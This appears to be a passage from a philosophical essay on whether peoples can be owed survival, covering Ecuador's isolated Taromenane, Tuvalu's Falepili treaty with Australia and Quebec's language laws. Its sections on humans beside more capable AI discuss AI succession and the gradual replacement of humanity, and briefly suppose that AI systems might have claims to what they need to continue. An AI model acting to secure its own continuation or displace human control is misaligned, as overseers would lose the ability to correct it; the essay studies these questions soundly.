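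The worst violence came from other Waorani. According to the official summary by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, nine Waorani killed between 12 and 26 Taromenane in May 2003, and an unknown number died in another attack in 2006. On 5 March 2013 Taromenane speared a Waorani couple, Ompore and Buganey. Government officials came to the area but took no concrete steps to prevent a reprisal. Twenty-five days after the spearing, relatives of the couple attacked an isolated group and killed between 30 and 50 people, including children. They took away two sisters aged about six and two, whom the judges call C. and D. to protect their identities.

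Ecuadorian prosecutors at first charged the attackers with genocide. The country's Constitutional Court required the trial judge to interpret that crime in light of Waorani culture, in which revenge can be a way of restoring balance between families. The prosecutors then changed the charge to homicide. The trial court convicted ten people and, after talks with Waorani elders, sentenced them to community work.

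No outsiders took part in the raid, but anthropologists testified that pressure from oil companies and loggers worsens conflicts among Waorani families, including those in isolation. A stronger society can therefore endanger a weaker one without its own people doing any of the killing, by crowding it and unsettling its relations with its neighbours.

### What the judges decided

The judges started from the principle of non-contact. They treated a people's decision to stay isolated as an exercise of its self-determination, and assessed each of Ecuador's measures by whether officials had taken the precautions needed to avoid contact and to stop others from forcing it. They added that Ecuador could not simply abandon these peoples, because it still had all its duties towards them.

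States must normally consult an indigenous people before approving a project on its land, but nobody can consult the Taromenane without making the contact they reject. So the judges adapted the duty. In every decision that may affect isolated peoples, officials must take the refusal of contact into account, act with precaution and keep any measure proportionate to its likely effect on their way of life.

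The judges then considered land, because people who live entirely from a forest cannot survive without it. They accepted the intangible zone and its buffer as a suitable safeguard but faulted the eight-year delay in marking them out. They also wanted a way to enlarge the zone when signs of the isolated groups appear outside it. The peoples' representatives had asked for an ordinary registered title, but the judges refused, partly because no one knows whose name it should be in and partly because private ownership might have removed the constitutional ban on extraction. A title would make sense only if these peoples freely chose to enter into contact.

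The most far-reaching part of the judgment concerns oil. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave the oil in three Yasuní fields underground in return for money from abroad. It received too little, and in 2013 the National Assembly declared drilling in Blocks 31 and 43 to be in the national interest. The declaration excluded the intangible zone but not its buffer zone, which both blocks overlap. In 2018 government patrols found signs of isolated people south of the blocks, and in 2019 the human rights secretariat warned the environment ministry that activity near the buffer zone could affect them. Ecuador produced no evidence that anyone had considered this information before allowing the work.

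The Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that this breached the precautionary principle, which requires a state to take effective measures against serious or irreversible harm even when science cannot yet establish that the harm will occur. In this case, the irreversible harm was contact. Oil companies had rules of conduct for their workers, but the judges thought these inadequate because they applied only after an encounter. Opinio Juris' *The Justiciability of the Precautionary Principle* (2025) describes the ruling as uncharted legal territory because the judges enforced precaution as a duty instead of using it only as an aid to interpretation.

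The court also held Ecuador responsible for failing to prevent the killings of 2013, because officials knew an attack was imminent and had the means to act. It lacked the information to say what the government could have done to prevent the killings of 2003 and 2006. Three of the seven judges dissented in part. One of them, the court's president, Hernández López (2024), disagreed in *Voto parcialmente disidente* with part of the finding that Ecuador had violated rights such as health, food and housing.

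The case could go ahead only because the judges were flexible about who may represent a people. Ecuador objected that the lawyers had no authorisation from the Tagaeri or Taromenane, and that some of the alleged victims had no known name. The objection to the lawyers came too late, but the judges answered it anyway. People who refuse all contact cannot sign a power of attorney, so requiring one would shut them out of court. The judges therefore let Ecuador's national indigenous confederation, CONAIE, and an environmental collective represent them, and counted other isolated groups in the area among the victims.

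The peoples themselves were victims in this case, alongside C. and D. as individuals. That makes the rights to land and self-determination group rights, though the judges did not choose between the collective and the corporate conception. Their judgment fits poorly with Raz's view that a collective right weakens as fewer people share the interest behind it. The judges did not know how many Taromenane there are, and drew no conclusion from the fact that there must be very few. A defender of Raz could reply that each of these people has an enormous amount at stake, including their life, so their case is much stronger than that of a dwindling language school. This seems right, but it also means that the judgment gives little help with a claim to survival where no individual is in danger.

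### What Ecuador has done

The judges signed the judgment in September 2024 and published it on 13 March 2025 with a press release, *For the First Time, the I/A Court H.R. Rules on the Scope* (2025). The judgment contained eighteen orders. Ecuador must investigate the killings of 2003 and 2006, set up a technical commission to evaluate the intangible zone, and create an effective legal remedy to protect these peoples' territory. Before Ecuador grants or renews an extraction licence, the environmental study must specifically consider the effects on isolated peoples. The judges did not order Ecuador to enlarge the zone.

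The judges also ordered the government to carry out the result of an August 2023 vote, in which about 59 per cent of Ecuadorian voters chose to leave the oil of Block 43 underground indefinitely. The government had set up a committee for this in May 2024 and closed a first well that August, but its plan allowed until the end of 2029 to close the rest. Wells near the buffer could therefore keep producing for six years after the vote.

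Primicias' *Conaie llama a respetar voluntad de pueblos Tagaeri y Taromename a aislarse* (2025) reports that four days after the judgment became public, leaders of CONAIE demanded that Ecuador comply within a year. In June 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights still listed the investigations into the killings among the outstanding reparations. Three months is too short to prove bad faith, but the earlier history is more discouraging, because Ecuador had good rules for years and enforced them badly.

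### Medicine and choice

Isolation harms individuals. A Taromenane child may die of an infection that a week of antibiotics would cure. A young woman who is unhappy among her relatives cannot judge whether to leave if she knows almost nothing about life elsewhere. A state that keeps doctors and teachers away might seem to put the protection of a culture ahead of the welfare of the people born into it. The anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued in the journal *Science* in 2015 that governments should plan carefully controlled contact, partly because small isolated populations are unlikely to survive in the long run.

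The usual reply is that refusing contact is these people's own choice. There is good evidence that they do refuse it. Tagae's family knew about the mission settlement and hid from it, and isolated groups have met intruders with spears. Contact is also medically dangerous, because people without immunity to common diseases can die of them in large numbers. The judges thought even returning C. and D. to their relatives was impossible, since it would have put the girls and the group at risk.

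The reply is a good argument against forced contact, but it does not show that every member has chosen isolation. A few adults may have made the decision two generations ago, and they were refusing missionaries and oil crews, not a clinic. Some of the refusal is probably fear, and outsiders have given them ample reason for it. Perhaps we can infer only that these groups do not want the kind of contact they have known, and that nobody has found a safe way to ask them about any other kind.

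The UN guidelines that the judges relied on do not presume that a people's wish for isolation will last forever. If the Taromenane came out of the forest and asked for medicine, non-contact would no longer be a reason to refuse them. In the terms used earlier, the people can waive its claim. But it has no procedure by which a single member could ask to leave while the others stay hidden.

For members who have already lost their isolation, the judges put the individual first. Officials took C. from her classroom by helicopter when she was a small child, without asking what she wanted, and years later a health worker drew her blood against her will. The judges treated these as wrongs to C. herself. They required the state to consult her about her own life, and did not suggest that her people's interest in its culture could decide for her.

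### Superior capability gives no title

European lawyers once had a theory that would have settled the dispute in the oil companies' favour. In *The Law of Nations* (1758), the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued that peoples who live by hunting occupy more land than they would need if they farmed it, and so have no reason to complain when more industrious nations take part of it. Ecuador's 1977 law reflected a similar idea, since it treated an inhabited forest as empty.

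By any economic measure, oil companies could get more out of Yasuní than the Taromenane do. The judges gave this no weight within the intangible zone itself. They held that exceptions to the ban on entry and extraction must be clearly stated in legislation and must serve either to protect the isolated peoples better or to deal with an exceptional emergency, so higher revenue does not justify an exception.

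The judges did not spell it out, but there is a good argument for this rule. If being able to use land more productively gave someone a right to it, owners would lose their land whenever a more capable user arrived. Ecuador would lose its oilfields to any foreign company that could run them better, and a farmer would lose her fields to any neighbour with better equipment. Hardly anyone accepts this principle among equals. People have tended to apply it only to those too weak to object, which suggests that their real basis for taking the land was strength, not productivity. Which use counts as more productive also depends on whose purposes count. Oil is worth a great deal in Quito but nothing to a Taromenane hunter, whose family eats the animals that the drilling frightens away.

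The benefits to others still matter, since oil money can pay for hospitals and many Ecuadorians are poor. States take private land for railways and reservoirs, and most people accept this if the owners receive fair compensation. A defender of drilling can ask why the Taromenane should be different. Compensation assumes that the owner can buy something with it. A family that loses a house can move to another, but nobody can offer the Taromenane an equivalent forest, or discuss terms with them, without ending the way of life the payment was meant to compensate for. So the argument shows that greater capability does not give a society title to a people's land. It leaves open whether a great enough public need could outweigh that people's claim.

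### Humans beside more capable AI

If AI systems came to run farms, mines and laboratories much better than people can, somebody might propose giving them the land and energy that people live on because the systems would make better use of it. This proposal extends Vattel's theory to AI, and the objection to the theory still applies because it never depended on the newcomers being human. Being more capable would not give AI systems a claim to these resources, though systems with interests of their own might have other claims, such as to what they need to continue.

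Other parts of the comparison are weaker. The duty in this case falls on a state that has ratified a treaty, accepts a court's authority and sends lawyers to argue before it. Even so, protection has been slow and patchy. Humans facing AI systems stronger than every government might have an equally good claim but nobody able to enforce it. While governments remain in charge, though, the judgment offers a usable model, because it required Ecuador to restrain private companies and loggers as well as its own officials. A government could owe its people the same kind of protection against firms that build dangerous systems. It would also have to act before people lose control, since rules that take effect only afterwards would have the same fault as the oil workers' code of conduct.

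The newcomers in Yasuní are also fellow humans. No one in the case claimed that an oil engineer's life matters more than a hunter's, and the judges could form some idea of what it means to lose a home or a sister. If the newcomers were AI systems, it would be doubtful whether the two sides were moral equals and whether they could understand each other.

Humanity was here long before any machine, but prior occupation seems to support its claim less strongly than it supports that of the Taromenane, who did not invite the oil companies. People build AI systems on purpose, and the systems have no homeland to return to. The Taromenane have also refused contact, and the judges protected that refusal. If the Taromenane left the forest one family at a time and settled in the nearest town, nothing in the judgment would oblige Ecuador to stop them, even if the last family's departure ended their separate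 life as a people. The gradual and voluntary replacement of humanity looks more like this than like an invasion.

Even if the Ecuadorian model fully succeeded, it would give humanity less than many people want. The Taromenane claim a forest where they can go on living as they do, and don't claim to govern Ecuador or decide where its civilisation is heading. By analogy, humans would be entitled to enough of the Earth to go on living in their own way while AI systems ran everything else. That would protect humanity's survival but would still count as AI succession. It would also leave people dependent on the stronger party's restraint. Ecuador's constitution, for example, forbids all extraction in the territories of isolated peoples, but another article allows drilling in protected and intangible areas if the president requests it and the National Assembly declares it in the national interest.

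## Tuvalu: what remains of a people that loses its land

Ecuador's isolated peoples still have a forest to defend, but the people of Tuvalu, a country of nine small coral islands roughly halfway between Hawaii and Australia, may lose all their land to the sea within a century. Australia has offered them somewhere else to live. If they accept one family at a time, every Tuvaluan might live a long and comfortable life while the Tuvaluan people ceased to exist. The African Charter's right of peoples to existence does not apply in the Pacific, so the right that matters most here is self-determination.

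### Governing oneself and leaving

Article 1 of the UN Charter of 1945 makes respect for the self-determination of peoples one of the purposes of the United Nations, but does not establish it as a right. The two human rights covenants of 1966 did so in a shared article, which gives peoples the right to decide their own political status and development. The article also forbids anyone to deprive a people of its means of subsistence, and it obliges the states that have joined the covenants to promote self-determination.

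Most peoples exercise this right inside an existing state, by taking part in its government or running some of their own affairs. Lawyers call this internal self-determination. External self-determination is a people's choice of its place among states, which may be independence, free association with another state or full integration into one. Colonies and peoples under foreign occupation clearly have this choice. Other peoples have no general right to secede, though some lawyers would make an exception where a state persecutes a people and shuts it out of government.

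A people that secedes keeps its land, whereas the people of Tuvalu, which has been independent since 1978, would leave by emigrating, as each of them has an individual right to do. The law of self-determination grew out of disputes over who should govern a territory, so it offers less guidance about a people that gives up its territory.

Self-determination does offer some protection. Völkerrechtsblog's *The ICJ's Historic Nod to Self-Determination and Climate Change Impacts* (2025) cites a 2024 opinion on the occupied Palestinian territory, in which the International Court of Justice held that self-determination also rules out attempts to scatter a people and break up its unity. That comes close to a right to survive as a group, since a government can disperse a population without killing anybody. But like the definition of genocide, this protection depends on the perpetrator's intent, and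 the countries whose emissions raise the sea are not trying to disperse the Tuvaluans.

A state's "right to exist" has much weaker support in law. Eighteenth- and nineteenth-century lawyers often credited states with fundamental rights, as if they were persons. In 1949 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, voted seven to five to leave a right to exist out of its draft declaration on the rights of states. Some members thought the right too obvious to state, while others worried that including it would raise the question of which entities deserved to be states. The General Assembly never adopted the declaration. A few scholars still defend such a right, but the prevailing view is that existing states rely on narrower rules, such as the ban on the use of force and respect for territorial integrity.

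Those rules restrain outsiders and do not oblige citizens to keep their state going. Czechoslovakia's parliament dissolved the country at the end of 1992, and the Czech and Slovak peoples carried on without it. So even if outsiders may not destroy a state, it does not follow that the people living in it must continue to exist.

### Can a state outlast its territory?

Tuvalu had 10,643 residents at its 2022 census. According to The Straits Times' *Leaders visit Pacific atoll Tuvalu at front line of climate change* (2026), the highest point in the capital, Funafuti, is two metres above the sea, and scientists fear the whole country could be unliveable by the end of the century. *Ova država mogla bi nestati s karte svijeta*, in the Croatian newspaper Večernji list, gives an official estimate that high tides will regularly flood more than half of the land by 2050. It also reports Prime Minister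 Feleti Teo's warning that 90 per cent could be uninhabitable by 2100.

These dates are uncertain. Coral islands can grow as well as shrink, because waves pile up sand and broken coral on their shores. In 2018 the geographer Paul Kench and colleagues compared aerial photographs with satellite images and found that Tuvalu's land area had increased by about 3 per cent since 1971, although the sea had risen. But that material comes from living reefs, and a marine heatwave in 2024 killed an estimated 99.9 per cent of the coral. The government is also reclaiming land, which might delay the loss of the islands by some decades.

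Under the usual legal test, from the 1933 Montevideo Convention, a state needs a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. Tuvalu could lose its territory and its resident population. Under its 2020 foreign policy, it insists that every country forming relations with it recognise its statehood as permanent, according to Devpolicy Blog's *The Australia-Tuvalu Falepili Union* (2023). In 2023 Tuvalu wrote into its constitution that the state will remain in perpetuity even if it loses its physical territory to climate change.

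The International Court of Justice's July 2025 opinion on climate change was important for Tuvalu because a constitution cannot settle how other states must treat the country, although advisory opinions do not bind states. Several governments had asked for a strong presumption that a state continues even after it has lost all its land and its population has left. The judges were more cautious, holding that an established state does not necessarily cease to be one when it loses one of its defining elements. They did not say when it would, and a Tuvalu without land or residents would have lost two elements. They also found that states need not redraw their maritime boundaries as coasts recede, which matters a great deal to a country with very little land and large fishing grounds.

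They said even less about self-determination. They thought rising seas were "not without consequences" for the exercise of the right, because they may displace populations and reduce a state's territory, but they did not spell out the consequences. They did hold that states are legally obliged to work together towards equitable solutions, which seems to fall well short of a duty to keep any particular people together.

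The judges disagreed about how far to go. Völkerrechtsblog reports that the vice-president, Julia Sebutinde, wanted the opinion to confirm that all states have a duty to protect the self-determination of the most vulnerable. Peter Tomka thought statehood and self-determination were both closely tied to territory, so a country that lost its land would tend to disappear as a legal subject too. The International Law Commission's study group on sea-level rise had concluded earlier in 2025 that a people cannot lose the continuity of its statehood without its consent. This favours Tuvalu, but it also implies that Tuvalu's people could consent to losing their statehood.

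Even if Tuvalu kept full statehood, Tuvaluans might not survive as a people. A government with an office in Brisbane could issue passports and sell fishing licences for decades after most of the islanders' grandchildren had stopped thinking of themselves as Tuvaluan. Tuvalu's plan for a "digital nation", which includes a virtual reconstruction of the islands and an archive of their culture, could likewise preserve much of the people's character without preserving the people. Statehood is still worth having, because it would give a scattered people an income and a government to act through.

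### The treaty with Australia

In August 2023 Tuvalu's then prime minister, Kausea Natano, proposed a treaty to Australia (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The two countries signed the Falepili Union that November, and it took effect in August 2024. *Falepili* is a Tuvaluan word for good neighbourliness, care and mutual respect. In the text published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT, *Treaty text Falepili Union*), both governments recognise that Tuvalu's statehood will continue despite sea-level rise. They also recognise the people's wish to keep living in their territory where possible, and promise to work together to help them stay. Australia must also let Tuvaluan citizens come to live, study and work.

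In return for these promises, Tuvalu gave up some of its freedom of action. It needs Australia's agreement for any security arrangement with another state, including arrangements on ports, telecommunications and energy as well as defence. Either government can end the treaty with twelve months' notice, and neither can take a dispute about it to court. If Australia withdrew, Tuvalu would lose the binding promise to recognise its statehood, perhaps when it needed that promise most. During a visit by Australia's prime minister in October 2026, an adviser to Tuvalu's government complained to reporters that signing the treaty did not entitle Australia to take over the country.

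Whimp, in *An Unthinkable Question*, argues that the treaty is less novel than press coverage suggested, because it continues legal and constitutional changes Tuvalu had already begun. A harder objection, from Ataneka (2026) in *A fairer Pacific migration system starts with Kiribati*, is that Australia has offered nothing comparable to neighbouring Kiribati, which has the same kind of islands and a much larger population. Kiribati switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to China in 2019, while Tuvalu stayed with Taiwan, and Ataneka doubts that this is a coincidence. If Australia were honouring a right that threatened peoples hold, Kiribati would have an equally good claim, so the treaty looks more like a bargain that Tuvalu was well placed to make.

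Australia offers Tuvaluans up to 280 places a year and allocates them by ballot. Applicants need no job offer, and there is no upper age limit. The first ballot ran from 16 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 8,750 registrations at A$25 each. Some news outlets, including NDTV in *Over 80% Of Citizens From This Pacific Nation Want To Move*, reported this as about four-fifths of the population. The true share is probably much lower. In the comments under Devpolicy Blog's *The first Falepili Union visa ballot* (2025), a reader pointed out that husbands and wives often registered separately with the same children, and that Tuvaluans already living in New Zealand applied as well. McAdam (2026), in *Mobility provisions in recent Australia–Pacific bilateral agreements*, adds that entering a cheap ballot shows that many people want to keep the option of leaving open, not that they have decided to leave.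 She also finds no empirical evidence that climate change is yet a significant reason people move from Tuvalu.

By the end of March 2026 Australia had issued about 240 of the first year's 280 visas (86 per cent), according to the Devpolicy Blog (2026). Fewer people have moved; the Australian High Commission's *The Falepili Mobility Pathway visa ballot reopens for Tuvaluans* (2026) put the number at more than 100 in April. A second ballot, for another 280 places, closed on 1 June. Tuvaluans can now also apply for 100 places a year under Australia's general Pacific visa, and Legit.ng's *New Zealand allocates permanent residence slots for citizens of 4 countries* (2026) lists a further 75 in New Zealand. Together the three schemes offer 455 places a year.

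### How long the islands would take to empty

At 280 places a year, all 10,643 residents would have left after 38 years if people in Tuvalu filled every place, nobody returned, and births and deaths cancelled out. A slightly better calculation adds each year's excess of births over deaths to the population, then subtracts the people who leave for good. The table assumes natural growth of 1 per cent a year. All its figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

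| Assumptions | Years to empty at 280 places a year | Years to empty at 455 places a year |
|---|---|---|
| Births equal deaths, nobody returns | 38 | 23 |
| 1 per cent growth, nobody returns | 48 | 27 |
| 1 per cent growth, a quarter of migrants return | 71 | 38 |
| 1 per cent growth, half of migrants return | 144 | 63 |

With 1 per cent growth and 280 places, the population would not fall if slightly more than three-fifths of the migrants came back. The result therefore depends heavily on how many migrants return, and after one year there is almost no evidence about that. Devpolicy Blog observes that other countries with open access to a richer labour market have generally not emptied.

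An island stops being a place where a community can live when the school or the clinic closes. That could happen with thousands of people still there, so the date the last resident leaves may be the wrong one to calculate. John Connell, a geographer quoted in TRT World's *What is a climate visa and why are Tuvalu residents desperate*, warns that a long exodus of workers could endanger the country's future. The visa ballot should limit the loss of workers a little, because it does not select for skills and fewer than a quarter of working-age Tuvaluans are in the labour force.

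### Moving together and moving apart

A people can survive emigration. Ataneka describes a church in Logan, near Brisbane, with a Tuvaluan pastor and hymns and sermons in Tuvaluan. Families built it up over decades as one relative followed another, though only 995 Tuvaluans lived in Australia at the 2021 census. He contrasts them with migrants from Kiribati, who were slightly more numerous but scattered, and had no churches or neighbourhoods of their own. So whether a people lasts abroad depends partly on whether its members settle near one another.

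Tuvaluans have also moved as a community before. In the 1940s, people from the island of Vaitupu bought Kioa, an island in Fiji, and settled there, and their descendants still live on it. A ballot, by contrast, picks households at random and leaves them to find homes wherever they can, so any community they form abroad will depend partly on luck.

In the early 1960s, when phosphate mining was ruining the land on Nauru, another small Pacific island, Australia offered to resettle all the Nauruans on Curtis Island, off Queensland, with Australian citizenship and some local self-government. They refused in 1964 because Australia would not let them keep a separate national identity, and Nauru became independent four years later. Accepting would not have cost any Nauruan their life, and many would probably have been better off materially, but they evidently thought they would lose something by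 ceasing to be a separate people. A value individualist can reply that each Nauruan valued belonging to a self-governing people, which is an interest of individuals. That reply seems correct as far as it goes, and it supports the collective conception. But it also means that Nauruans who no longer cared about belonging to such a people could have accepted the offer without wronging anybody.

### Who may decide to leave

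Self-determination protects a people's power to decide its future, including the power to give up its state or its land. It would be strange if a right meant to protect the Tuvaluans' freedom obliged them to stay on sinking islands. But nobody in Tuvalu has yet made such a decision. The government signed the treaty without a referendum. Two months later, voters replaced much of parliament, and the new government kept the treaty. This gives the treaty some democratic backing as an *option* to move, but it falls far short of a decision by the people to disperse.

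Thousands of separate decisions to leave do not add up to a collective decision to leave. Imagine an island of a hundred families, of whom forty-five want to move abroad. The other fifty-five want to stay, but only if at least sixty families remain, because below that number the school closes and the supply ship stops coming. The forty-five leave, and the rest soon follow, even though most of the families wanted to stay and would have voted to keep the community going. Every family acted within its rights, but no one asked them what they wanted for the island as a whole. A vote might have helped, for example if it had led them to pay for the school out of common funds.

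If the whole people voted and most chose to leave, the majority could probably bind everyone on matters that belong to all of them, such as merging Tuvalu with another state. It could not order the minority off the islands, except perhaps in an emergency that threatened their lives, because each citizen has a right to live in her own country. Those who stayed could fairly ask for a share of the fishing income, but they could not demand that the others stay too. They would keep their homes but might lose the community that made them want to stay, and no voting rule can prevent this without forcing people to stay who want to leave.

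International practice suggests that a valid decision would need an impartial vote, open to all adults, in which people choose freely and with full knowledge of what will change. The UN General Assembly set these conditions in 1960 for territories that want to integrate with an existing state. Indonesia's 1969 vote in West Papua fell far short of them. About a thousand people selected by the authorities voted unanimously for Indonesian rule, under military pressure. Tuvalu's own origins are a better example. Its islands and what is now Kiribati were part of the same British colony, and in 1974 more than nine in ten voters in Tuvalu's islands chose to separate.

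A bare majority seems too little to decide on breaking up a people, a step that is almost impossible to reverse. Tokelau, three atolls administered by New Zealand, voted in 2006 and 2007 on whether to govern itself in free association with New Zealand. Approval required a two-thirds majority. About 60 per cent voted in favour the first time and 64 per cent the second, so Tokelau's status did not change. Breaking up a people is harder to undo than changing its constitutional status, so it should need at least as much support, and probably a second vote some years after the first. A vote would also require a decision about who belongs to the people. By one estimate, 6,000 to 7,000 Tuvaluans live in New Zealand, and their votes could decide the result for islands where they no longer live.

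A family that leaves because salt water has ruined its garden has made a real choice, and Australia should respect it. But the people who made staying so bad are still responsible, just as an arsonist is still responsible when a man jumps from the burning house. Even a free and unanimous vote would leave out the next generation, which matters if the right belongs to the community and not just to its living members.

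Humanity's gradual replacement by AI would fail most of these tests. Couples decide how many children to have and voters decide which systems should govern them, but no one asks people whether humanity should end. If self-determination applied to humanity, it would give people a strong complaint against anyone who kept that question from coming up, and a much weaker one against an end they had really chosen, if anyone could hold such a vote. The standard for that choice would also have to be higher than for Tuvalu, because nobody would be left to reconsider after the last human generation. A Tuvaluan's grandchildren in Brisbane can still learn the language and, if the islands are there, go back.

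## Quebec and the survival of a language

Many French-speaking Quebecers fear that their great-grandchildren will speak English, even though they have land, a parliament and a prosperous economy, and no flood or army threatens them. Only about one person in fifty in Canada and the United States lives mainly in French, and a Montreal family can switch to English in two generations without moving. If every French-speaking family did so, the group would not survive as a culture, though nobody would have been killed or driven from their home. Quebec has used laws to prevent this for half a century, and those laws prompted much of the philosophical debate about whether anyone can be owed the survival of a culture.

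### The language laws

Before the 1970s, parents in Quebec could generally choose between French and English schools. Most immigrants chose English, which led to better jobs. French speakers could no longer offset this with large families, because their birth rate had fallen steeply in the 1960s. In August 1977, Quebec's National Assembly adopted the Charter of the French Language, often called Bill 101, which made French the normal language of government, work, commerce and education.

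Quebec requires children in the publicly funded system to attend French primary and secondary schools unless they qualify for an exemption. Children usually qualify if one parent is a Canadian citizen who received most of their primary education in English in Canada. A Canadian who went to an English primary school in Toronto can therefore send her son to an English school in Montreal, while her French-speaking neighbours, whose ancestors arrived in the seventeenth century, generally cannot. About nine in ten pupils whose first language is neither French nor English now go to French schools.

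The rules that protect the Taromenane mainly restrain outsiders. Quebec's school rules also restrain francophones, because their own free choices could undermine the language.

The 1977 law also banned commercial signs in any language but French. The Supreme Court of Canada struck down the ban in 1988, ruling in *Ford* that it breached freedom of expression but that Quebec could require French on every sign. Quebec restored much of the ban by invoking the "notwithstanding clause" of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which lets a legislature override certain rights for five years at a time. Under *Ford*, a legislature need not justify using the clause, according to CityNews' *Quebec's Bill 21 lands in the Supreme Court* (2026). Since 1993 Quebec has allowed other languages on signs as long as French clearly predominates.

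A 2022 reform known as Bill 96 extended the duty to operate in French to smaller firms and capped enrolment at English-language CEGEPs, the junior colleges that Quebecers usually enter at 17. Officials must now write only in French to most immigrants who have been in the province for at least six months. In September 2026 the provincial election office announced that it would mail its voter information in French only, with a QR code leading to an English version. Vernier (2026) reports in *Documents électoraux en français seulement* that the office had asked for an exemption, but the language minister refused. Laval News reports in *Quebec civil court judge forces government to issue bilingual election information cards* that a judge then ordered bilingual cards.

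French in Quebec is secure by most standards. In the 2021 census, the latest with published language figures, about 94 per cent of Quebecers said they could hold a conversation in French, and 77.5 per cent spoke mainly French at home. The number of people speaking mainly French at home had risen slightly since 2016, but their share had fallen from 79 per cent, which politicians often cite as proof of decline. The share fell partly because of immigration, and a family that speaks Arabic at home may still work and study in French.

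The Parti Québécois, which wants Quebec to become independent, returned to power on 5 October 2026. The Canadian Press' *QuickQuotes* (2026) reports that it won 59 seats, five short of a majority. Its language minister, Pascal Bérubé, plans a bill in 2027 that would extend the schooling rules to English-language CEGEPs. Head Topics' *Quebec Plans 2027 Bill to Reform French Language Charter* quotes him as wanting to make sure that French "is there forever". All three opposition parties object to the CEGEP measure, so it probably won't pass in this parliament.

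A Supreme Court ruling on 27 November 2026 strengthened the legal basis for the language laws. The court upheld most of Bill 21, a separate Quebec law that bars teachers, police officers and some other officials from wearing religious symbols at work, and found that Quebec had mostly used the override properly, according to CityNews' *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec's secularism law* (2026). Bill 96 relies on the same clause, but that protection for Bill 96 expires in June 2027 unless the National Assembly renews it. Four of the seven judges also held that courts may declare a breach of rights while an override is in force, though Torys' *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the court declined to do so here. The override does not apply to the constitutional right of English-speaking minorities to schools in their own language, so Quebec could not use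 it to abolish English schools.

### Taylor: laws that create future members

The Montreal philosopher Charles Taylor defended the language laws in his essay *The Politics of Recognition* (1992). He begins with a common liberal view, which he takes from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. On this view, a government must treat its citizens with equal respect, so it may not take sides between their ideas of a good life. If it did, it would be telling those who disagreed that their views counted for less. Quebec's governments do take sides, because they treat the survival of French culture as a good even though some citizens would rather raise their children in English.

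Taylor thinks Quebec's laws cannot be reconciled with neutrality by treating French as a resource, like clean air, that the state preserves for anyone who wants it. He thinks this description does fit some of Canada's federal policies on bilingualism. An office that answers letters in French serves people who already speak it, but Quebec's laws also aim to ensure that people in the future will want to speak it. Such policies "actively seek to create members of the community", he writes, and so cannot be just a service to people who already exist. The Parti Québécois has since come close to stating this aim. Its promises in *Protection du français au Québec et fling-flang libéral* (2026) include measurable targets for "language transfers", the demographers' term for people adopting a new main language at home.

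Taylor therefore argues for a different kind of liberalism, in which a society may pursue a shared idea of the good if it respects those who don't share it and protects everyone's fundamental rights. He counts life, liberty, due process, free speech and the free practice of religion among these rights. He considers a shopkeeper's freedom to put up an English sign a lesser privilege, which a government may restrict for a strong enough reason. The line is less clear than he suggests, because the judges in the Ford case thought the sign was a matter of free expression.

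Taylor is right about the aim of these laws, but their justification might still lie in the interests of people now alive. A grandmother in Trois-Rivières who wants her descendants to speak French has that interest now. Francophone parents may also face the same problem as the hundred island families in the Tuvalu example. Each couple may think that its own child would gain from an English education, even if they would all rather live in a French-speaking city, and a rule that binds everyone can give them what they prefer. So a value individualist can explain much of Bill 101. But this explanation leaves out the idea behind *la survivance* (the French Canadian word for the people's endurance) that the language is worth passing on whether or not enough people want it.

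The interests of future people do less to justify preserving French. If a girl born in Montreal in 2060 has English as her mother tongue, she will still grow up in a rich culture and probably won't feel that anything is missing. It is hard to believe that Quebec owes it to her in particular to make her a French speaker.

Taylor's argument also doesn't establish a full right to survive. If it succeeds, it shows that a society *may* work for its own survival and that the rest of Canada should let it. He describes the demand as "that we let cultures defend themselves, within reasonable bounds". This is a claim against outsiders, and it assumes that the culture still has people who want to defend it.

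### Habermas: cultures are not species

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas replied to Taylor in *Multiculturalism* (1994), a collection of responses to the essay. He thinks that because people form their identities within a shared culture, a state that respects individuals must protect that culture too, if necessary with subsidies or self-government. But in his view the state does this for the sake of the members, and he sees no need for a further right held by the group.

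Habermas's main objection is to guaranteeing survival. Conservationists can save a species of heron by protecting its marsh, but a culture normally continues because the people who grow up in it become convinced that it is worth carrying on. He concludes that a state can make this possible but cannot guarantee it without taking away the members' "freedom to say yes or no". Even majority cultures whose members feel safe stay alive through revision and borrowing from others, sometimes so much that they break with their own traditions.

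It isn't clear how much of this counts against Quebec. Someone who went to a French school can still read English novels, marry an English speaker or move to Vancouver, so Bill 101 doesn't guarantee that French will survive. Young children also have to learn a language before they can accept or reject one. Kwame Anthony Appiah, writing in the same volume, points out that adults have to raise children according to adult values, because children don't start with values of their own. But he thinks that requiring francophone parents to have their children taught in French goes too far. He compares a generation that imposes its way of life on the next to parents who insist on an arranged marriage. Habermas's objection seems strongest against the CEGEP proposal, because students of eighteen are old enough to decide against studying in French, and the government would be overriding their decision.

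Appiah also argues that people who want their culture to survive want it to pass down to their own descendants. Quebecers, for example, would not be satisfied if Canada paid a group of unrelated people on a South Pacific island to speak Quebec French and keep up Quebec's customs. In the terms used earlier, they want both the group and its character to continue.

### Does a group matter apart from its members?

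Habermas's view that protection exists for the members' sake is close to value individualism, the view that only the lives of individual human beings have ultimate value. The legal philosopher Michael Hartney defended value individualism under that name in *Some Confusions Concerning Collective Rights* (1991).

Hartney thought that defenders of group rights often confuse the claim that communities matter enormously to people with the claim that communities have moral rights. He accepted the first but denied that the second follows from it. If French matters because of what it does for Quebecers, then any duty a government has to protect it is owed to individual Quebecers. This holds even though French is a shared good, because each citizen may have a right to something that only many people together can produce, such as a safe street.

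A legislature can give legal rights to a group, much as it gives them to a company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that violating such a right may also wrong the group morally. If the constitution gives Quebec control of its schools, the federal government arguably wrongs Quebec by seizing them, even if Quebec had no moral right to run schools before the constitution existed. A value individualist can accept this arrangement because its whole point is to benefit people.

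I think the best argument for value individualism is an imaginary case in which a group does well and its members do badly. French might flourish in Quebec for another thousand years and produce great poets throughout, even though every speaker would have been happier in another language and nobody anywhere cared for the poems. It is hard to say what would be good about this. Some people will answer that a living language is valuable in itself, as a cathedral is, but they would still have to show that somebody owes the language its survival, because on Raz's account value alone does not confer rights.

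### Do people need one particular culture?

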